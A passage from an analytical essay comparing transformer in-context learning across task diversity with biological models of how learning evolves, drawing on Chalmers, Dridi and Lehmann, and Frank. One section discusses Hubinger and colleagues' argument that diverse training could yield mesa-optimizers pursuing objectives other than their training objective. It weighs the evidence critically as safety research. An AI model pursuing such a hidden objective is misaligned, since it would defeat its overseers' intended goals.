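In all the experiments on regression, Markov chains and topics, the task stayed the same throughout each sequence. If a sequence stands for a lifetime, the experiments cover only the pattern in which Stephens expected learning to evolve, where the environment changes between lifetimes but stays stable within each one.

Several researchers have matched other parts of the two cases. Frank (2026), in *Generalization as the great leap in evolvability*, calls natural selection a learning algorithm, with gene-regulatory connections as the parameters, past selection as the training data and novel environments as the test data. Chalmers (1990), in *The Evolution of Learning*, evolved learning rules for small neural networks and treated each task as part of the environment. The table also lists matches that are only inferences from the results.

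| Transformer experiments | Biology | Who makes the match |
|---|---|---|
| Training changes the weights | Selection changes the genes | Frank; Lange and Sprekeler |
| Activity changes within a sequence | Behaviour changes within a lifetime | Lange and Sprekeler, for recurrent networks |
| Task | Environment | Chalmers |
| Training loss | Fitness in past environments | Frank |
| New-task loss | Fitness in new environments | Frank |
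| Penalty on large weights | Cost of gene connections | Kouvaris and colleagues |
| Context length | Length of life | Inference |
| Number of tasks, $M$ | Number of challenges that keep recurring | Inference |
| Memorizing predictor | Inherited set of conditional responses | Inference |

Two differences affect almost every row. First, a transformer receives the right answer after each prediction, however bad the prediction was, whereas an animal often has to try an action to find out what reward it brings. A transformer therefore loses nothing by exploring. Second, each training step mixes sequences from many tasks, while a generation of fruit flies experiences one environment, so such training has no counterpart to the slow change that erased plasticity in Rago and colleagues' simulation.

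### Two kinds of flexibility

A memorizing transformer uses its context to identify which stored task it has been given, except when $M = 1$. With one stored vector, dMMSE gives that vector all the weight whatever the examples show, so its response is fixed. In regression, the boundary between fixed and flexible behaviour therefore lies between one task and two, whereas the crossing test put the base model's task-diversity threshold at about $2^{14}$.

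The usual biological condition, $r - c > f$, compares learning with a single fixed response. It cannot predict the higher threshold, because dMMSE and ridge regression both count as flexible responses. Dridi and Lehmann (2016), in *Environmental complexity favors the evolution of learning*, make a similar criticism of earlier biological models. Most of those models compare learners with individuals that have only one inherited action, although learning more likely evolved in animals that already had innate plasticity, meaning inborn responses to particular stimuli.

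| Kind of behaviour | In networks | In animals |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed response | dMMSE with one task | A fly's inherited preference for orange |
| Choice among stored responses | dMMSE with two or more tasks | Birds that begin courting when the days lengthen |
| Response worked out from experience | Ridge regression | Flies that avoid whichever fruit was bitter |

Dridi and Lehmann distinguish innate plasticity from learning by where the information about the right action comes from. Genes supply it in innate plasticity, while in learning the animal acquires it during its life. By this criterion a memorizing transformer does not learn, since the context only selects a vector that the weights already contain. The transformer would count as learning under the broader definition, which includes any change in behaviour that results from experience. The resemblance to the birds is also imperfect,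 because dMMSE can combine evidence from many examples to identify the task, while an inborn response may need only one cue.

Wang and colleagues draw the same line in their work on world models, where they call the two mechanisms environment recognition and environment learning.

Alternating between two environments improved the flies' learning in general, including with apple and tomato, whereas a transformer trained on two tasks just stores both. But the flies could already learn before the experiment began, so selection only had to improve that ability, while the transformers started from random weights. The number of environments in the fly experiment therefore doesn't indicate how many tasks a network needs.

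### Biological models with a list to store

Dridi and Lehmann built a model in which storage competes with learning. An animal faces $N_s$ different challenges and has $m$ memory slots. Its genes fill $g$ of the slots with correct responses, and the rest hold responses that it learns and later forgets. The average payoff is

$$\frac{g}{N_s}\,\pi_C + \left(1-\frac{g}{N_s}\right)\left[P_L\,\pi_L + (1-P_L)\,\pi_U\right],$$

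where $\pi_C$, $\pi_L$ and $\pi_U$ are the payoffs from inborn, learned and guessed responses. $P_L$ is the probability that the animal still remembers a challenge that its genes do not cover.

A hypothetical animal has ten slots. At each step it faces the same challenge as before with probability 0.9, and otherwise a random one. An inborn response scores 1, a learned response 0.9 and a guess 0.5.

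| Number of challenges | All ten slots inborn | Nine inborn, one for learning |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 20 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 0.55 | 0.87 |

If an animal has ten slots and faces only ten challenges, it does best with an inborn response to each. If it faces more than ten, it does better to use one slot for learning instead of a tenth inborn response, because it can reuse that slot for whatever challenge it currently faces.

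The challenges in this model are the same in every generation. Dridi and Lehmann use this to argue against the consensus that learning requires change between generations. In their view, a large number of challenges can be enough, provided that each one recurs soon enough for the animal to use what it learned. Transformer training also repeats the same $M$ tasks, but a regression sequence contains only one task, while an animal meets many challenges in one life. Selection favors learning in this model only because memory is limited, since inborn responses are always right. Gibson and colleagues give a similar explanation for their upper threshold with Markov chains, but limited memory does not explain the regression threshold of the base model, which stayed the same when Raventós and colleagues widened the network.

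Chalmers varied the number of tasks directly. Each genome in his simulation had 35 bits, which set the coefficients of a formula for changing a network's connections. The formula could use a connection's current strength, its input, its output and the correct output. Every network started with random connections and made about ten passes through the examples of one task. A formula's fitness was its average score over all the tasks in its environment. After 1,000 generations, Chalmers tested the best formula on ten tasks from outside that environment, where chance performance was 50%.

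| Tasks during evolution | Score on those tasks | Score on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.7% | 53% |
| 20 | 92.3% | 91.9% |

The two scores became close at about ten tasks. In roughly a fifth of the runs with settings like those in the second row, evolution produced the delta rule, which scored 98%. This standard method changes each connection in proportion to the error. With a single task, evolution produced formulas that moved the connections towards the answer to that task. Chalmers compares this process to the development of an innate ability.

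Chalmers's simulations are the closest evolutionary counterpart to the transformer experiments, and the number of tasks has an effect in the same direction. The figure of ten tasks probably reflects the tiny genome. Many of the tasks had twelve examples with yes-or-no answers, so a 35-bit genome could not store the answers to even three of them. Chalmers ran every simulation for about the same time, so nobody knows whether more generations would have made the formulas that evolved on eight tasks more general or less. He warns against applying the result directly to animals, whose genes also specify much of the brain's initial structure.

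### What learning and storing cost

Biological models usually assume that learning takes time, causes early mistakes and requires tissue that must be maintained, while a fixed response has none of these drawbacks. In Kozielska and Weissing's simulations, learning takes time away from foraging. But in environments where replicate populations evolved different outcomes, those with fewer learning episodes tended to perform worse, and the extra foraging often did not make up for it. Some populations lost learning even though keeping it might have given them higher fitness, and some of these evolved it again. Transformers trained on 94 Markov chains also reached different outcomes under identical conditions, so in either field the average result near a boundary can hide two distinct outcomes.

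A transformer saves no time by memorizing, because it runs the same layers at every position whether they compute dMMSE or ridge. Ridge, the general method, makes worse predictions on the training tasks while the context is short.

The two stored tasks $+1$ and $-1$ from the first worked example show how this price depends on length. Suppose that every input is 1 and the noise variance is 0.25. Averaged over all the predictions in a sequence, ridge has an extra squared error of

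- 0.042 in a sequence of 16 examples,
- 0.011 in a sequence of 100,
- 0.002 in a sequence of 1,000.

Poor early predictions matter less in a long sequence, just as an animal's early mistakes matter less over a long life. This supports comparing context length to lifespan, but the comparison does not hold in every problem. When Nguyen and Reddy trained networks to copy a label from the context, longer contexts raised the threshold, because the network had to learn to pick out one item among more distractors.

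Storage is the requirement that grows with $M$. In Cagnetta and Christensen's topic model, this growth widens the range of corpus sizes in which the general solution lasts. The classic biological condition has no such term, because its fixed response is a single action that carries no inheritance penalty however many environments there are. To reproduce the transformer threshold, models of animal learning would need a penalty for inherited responses, as in Dridi and Lehmann's limited memory.

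### Averages and products

Training minimizes a loss averaged over sequences, while a lineage's growth depends on the product of its fitness over generations. The contrast is weaker for transformers that predict symbols. Their loss is the sum of $-\log p$ over the symbols that occurred, and

$$-\sum_t \log p_t = -\log \prod_t p_t .$$

Minimizing this sum is the same as maximizing the product of the probabilities given to what happens. One prediction that gives almost no probability to what happens can therefore ruin the total, as one disastrous generation can ruin a lineage. By contrast, an agent trained on total reward, the animals in Dridi and Lehmann's model, and the learning rules in Chalmers's all have truly additive objectives.

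However, multiplication alone would not push a transformer towards the general method, because the stored list is disastrous only on unfamiliar tasks, and training contains none. Likewise, multiplication would penalize a lineage for relying on stored responses only if unfamiliar environments kept appearing during selection.

### Penalties on complexity

A penalty on connections made Kouvaris and colleagues' gene networks generalize better, and weight decay lowered the number of tasks a transformer needed to learn regression in context. In Nguyen and Reddy's theory, however, a weight penalty makes copying from the context fade, even though copying is the general method. A penalty favours whichever solution uses less of what it penalizes, and that is not always the general one.

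It is also unclear how strongly biology penalizes complexity. Frank thinks it does so less than classical statistics does. But Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) argue in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that evolution should favour compact designs, because it selects DNA, which specifies a brain only indirectly through an "information funnel". Gradient descent has no such funnel because it sets every weight directly. Both claims can be true, since a genome can limit how much information reaches the brain without penalizing each extra connection. If the funnel matters, a brain should switch from stored responses to a general method at a smaller number of tasks than a network trained by gradient descent, but nobody has tested this.

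### Do diverse tasks produce learned optimizers?

Hubinger and colleagues applied a similar argument to AI safety. They argued that diverse tasks make a trained network more likely to be a "mesa-optimizer", which searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. They worried that such a network might pursue an objective different from the one it was trained on.

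Their model measures effort in bits, where one bit halves the number of remaining candidate policies. Training has $P$ bits to spend on an environment with $N$ different instances, each of which needs its own policy. It can spend $f(x)$ of them on giving the network the ability to do $x$ bits of search when it runs. The remainder goes into tuning policies in advance, and the instances have to share it. Training then chooses the $x$ that maximizes

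$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N} + x .$$

Suppose each bit of search takes 100 bits of training, so that $f(x) = 100x$, and let $P = 10{,}000$. Search alone then provides 100 bits for each instance, however many instances there are. Tuning alone provides 1,000 bits for each of 10 instances, but only 10 bits for each of 1,000. The best choice switches from tuning to search at $N = 100$. The switch is abrupt because $f$ is linear. If $f(x)$ grew as $x^2$, the best amount of search would rise gradually with $N$.

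The transformer experiments match the direction of this argument, since a longer list of tasks favours a method that works out the answer when the network runs. They differ on the effect of further training. In the formula, raising $P$ never lowers the best $x$, but transformers trained on a moderate number of tasks learn the general method and then lose it. The formula doesn't predict this loss because it lets the benefits of tuning and search add up without limit. If each instance needed only $B$ bits, tuning alone would be enough once $P$ reached $NB$, and search would no longer help.

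The assumption that the cost $f(x)$ does not depend on $N$ is also weak. An efficient search exploits the structure of its problems. For example, finding the longest route through a network of one-way roads is easy if no route can loop back, but hard in general. More varied problems share less structure, so a search that handles all of them may take more training to find. Hubinger and colleagues concede that the cost will depend on the environment, but expect the dependence to be small.

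The evidence is weakest for the step from "general method" to "optimizer". The circuit that counts transitions in a Markov chain does not search. Ridge regression minimizes an error, but a network can compute the answer without trying candidates. The linear attention layer that von Oswald and colleagues found to perform a step of gradient descent comes closest to a learned optimizer in these experiments. By the definition above, even the memorizing predictor arguably counts as one, because it scores every stored task against the context. The threshold experiments therefore support the claim that diverse tasks favour general methods, but provide little evidence about whether a network will acquire objectives of its own.

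Hubinger and colleagues also argue that training on a single long maze could produce a general solver if the preference for short descriptions is strong enough, because a list of turns through the maze may take more bits to describe than a general procedure for solving mazes. The regression results fit this argument, since networks tended to start with ridge at about the number of tasks where the memorizing solution became more complex than ridge. At moderate $M$, however, additional training overrode the preference for the simpler solution. A single regression task doesn't test the maze example, because its eight numbers probably take fewer bits to describe than any general method.

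They illustrate the first argument with an evolutionary analogy, which they do not expect "to live up to intense scrutiny". In the analogy, plants have simple inherited policies because selection is spread over many circumstances, while animals with nervous systems can work out what to do on the spot. In the biological models, diverse environments favour learning only if experience is reliable and life is long enough to use it. The analogy leaves out both conditions. Neither appears in the formula, because it assumes that search helps fully from the start in every instance.

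One proposed precaution is to train many systems on restricted tasks instead of one system on everything. The experiments suggest that this keeps a network from learning a general method only if the number of tasks is small, and that narrowing their range just limits where the method works. Goddard and colleagues found that networks trained on many tasks from a narrow region still learned to handle new tasks inside that region.

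### Evolution as a learning process

The claim that evolution itself learns concerns a different level from learning by an individual animal. Watson and Szathmáry (2016), in *How Can Evolution Learn?*, argue that formal links between evolution and learning theory might explain how populations become more evolvable, how ecosystems become organized and how new kinds of individual arise. Evolution in this sense corresponds to training a transformer's weights, while an animal's learning corresponds to the network's use of its context. Evolution can learn without producing individuals that learn, as it did with Parter and colleagues' logic circuits.

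Kounios argues in a thesis that selection on gene interactions works like a simple form of associative learning, which can do better on future cases because they share regularities with past ones. This is a reply to the standard objection that selection cannot favour a structure for benefits it has not yet produced. Transformers are a clear example, because they become able to solve new tasks as a by-product of learning old ones, even though training never rewards success on the new tasks.

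Wagner (2022) explains why evolvability arises more easily as a by-product than through selection for evolvability itself. If a mutation changes only evolvability, selection can act on it only indirectly, through its future effects. This indirect selection is weaker and works only under restrictive conditions. He describes an evolution experiment in which some mutations improved both fitness and evolvability, and suggests that such mutations may not be rare. The same reasoning explains why generality can disappear, as it did in transformers and in Kouvaris and colleagues' gene networks, because neither training nor selection protected it.

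Frank also predicts which organisms should generalize best. Very large networks often predict new data better than medium-sized ones with just enough parameters to fit their training data. From this he infers that organisms with more complex gene regulation should find more general solutions, so yeast should generalize better than bacteria, and multicellular organisms better than yeast. He expects older regulatory circuits to be more general than recent ones, because a network's error on new data can fall again late in training.

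The transformer results give reasons to doubt both predictions. In arithmetic with 256 training tasks, a six-layer network lost its ability to solve new tasks, while a four-layer network kept it. In Gu and colleagues' comparison, the learner with far more weights did worse on new tasks. Longer training also removed this ability at moderate $M$. The likely reason is that "new data" can mean either fresh sequences from familiar tasks or sequences from an unfamiliar task. A large network can predict the first extremely well and still fail on the second, which is closer to the situation of an organism in a novel environment. A comparison of yeast with bacteria would therefore also have to account for how varied their past environments were.
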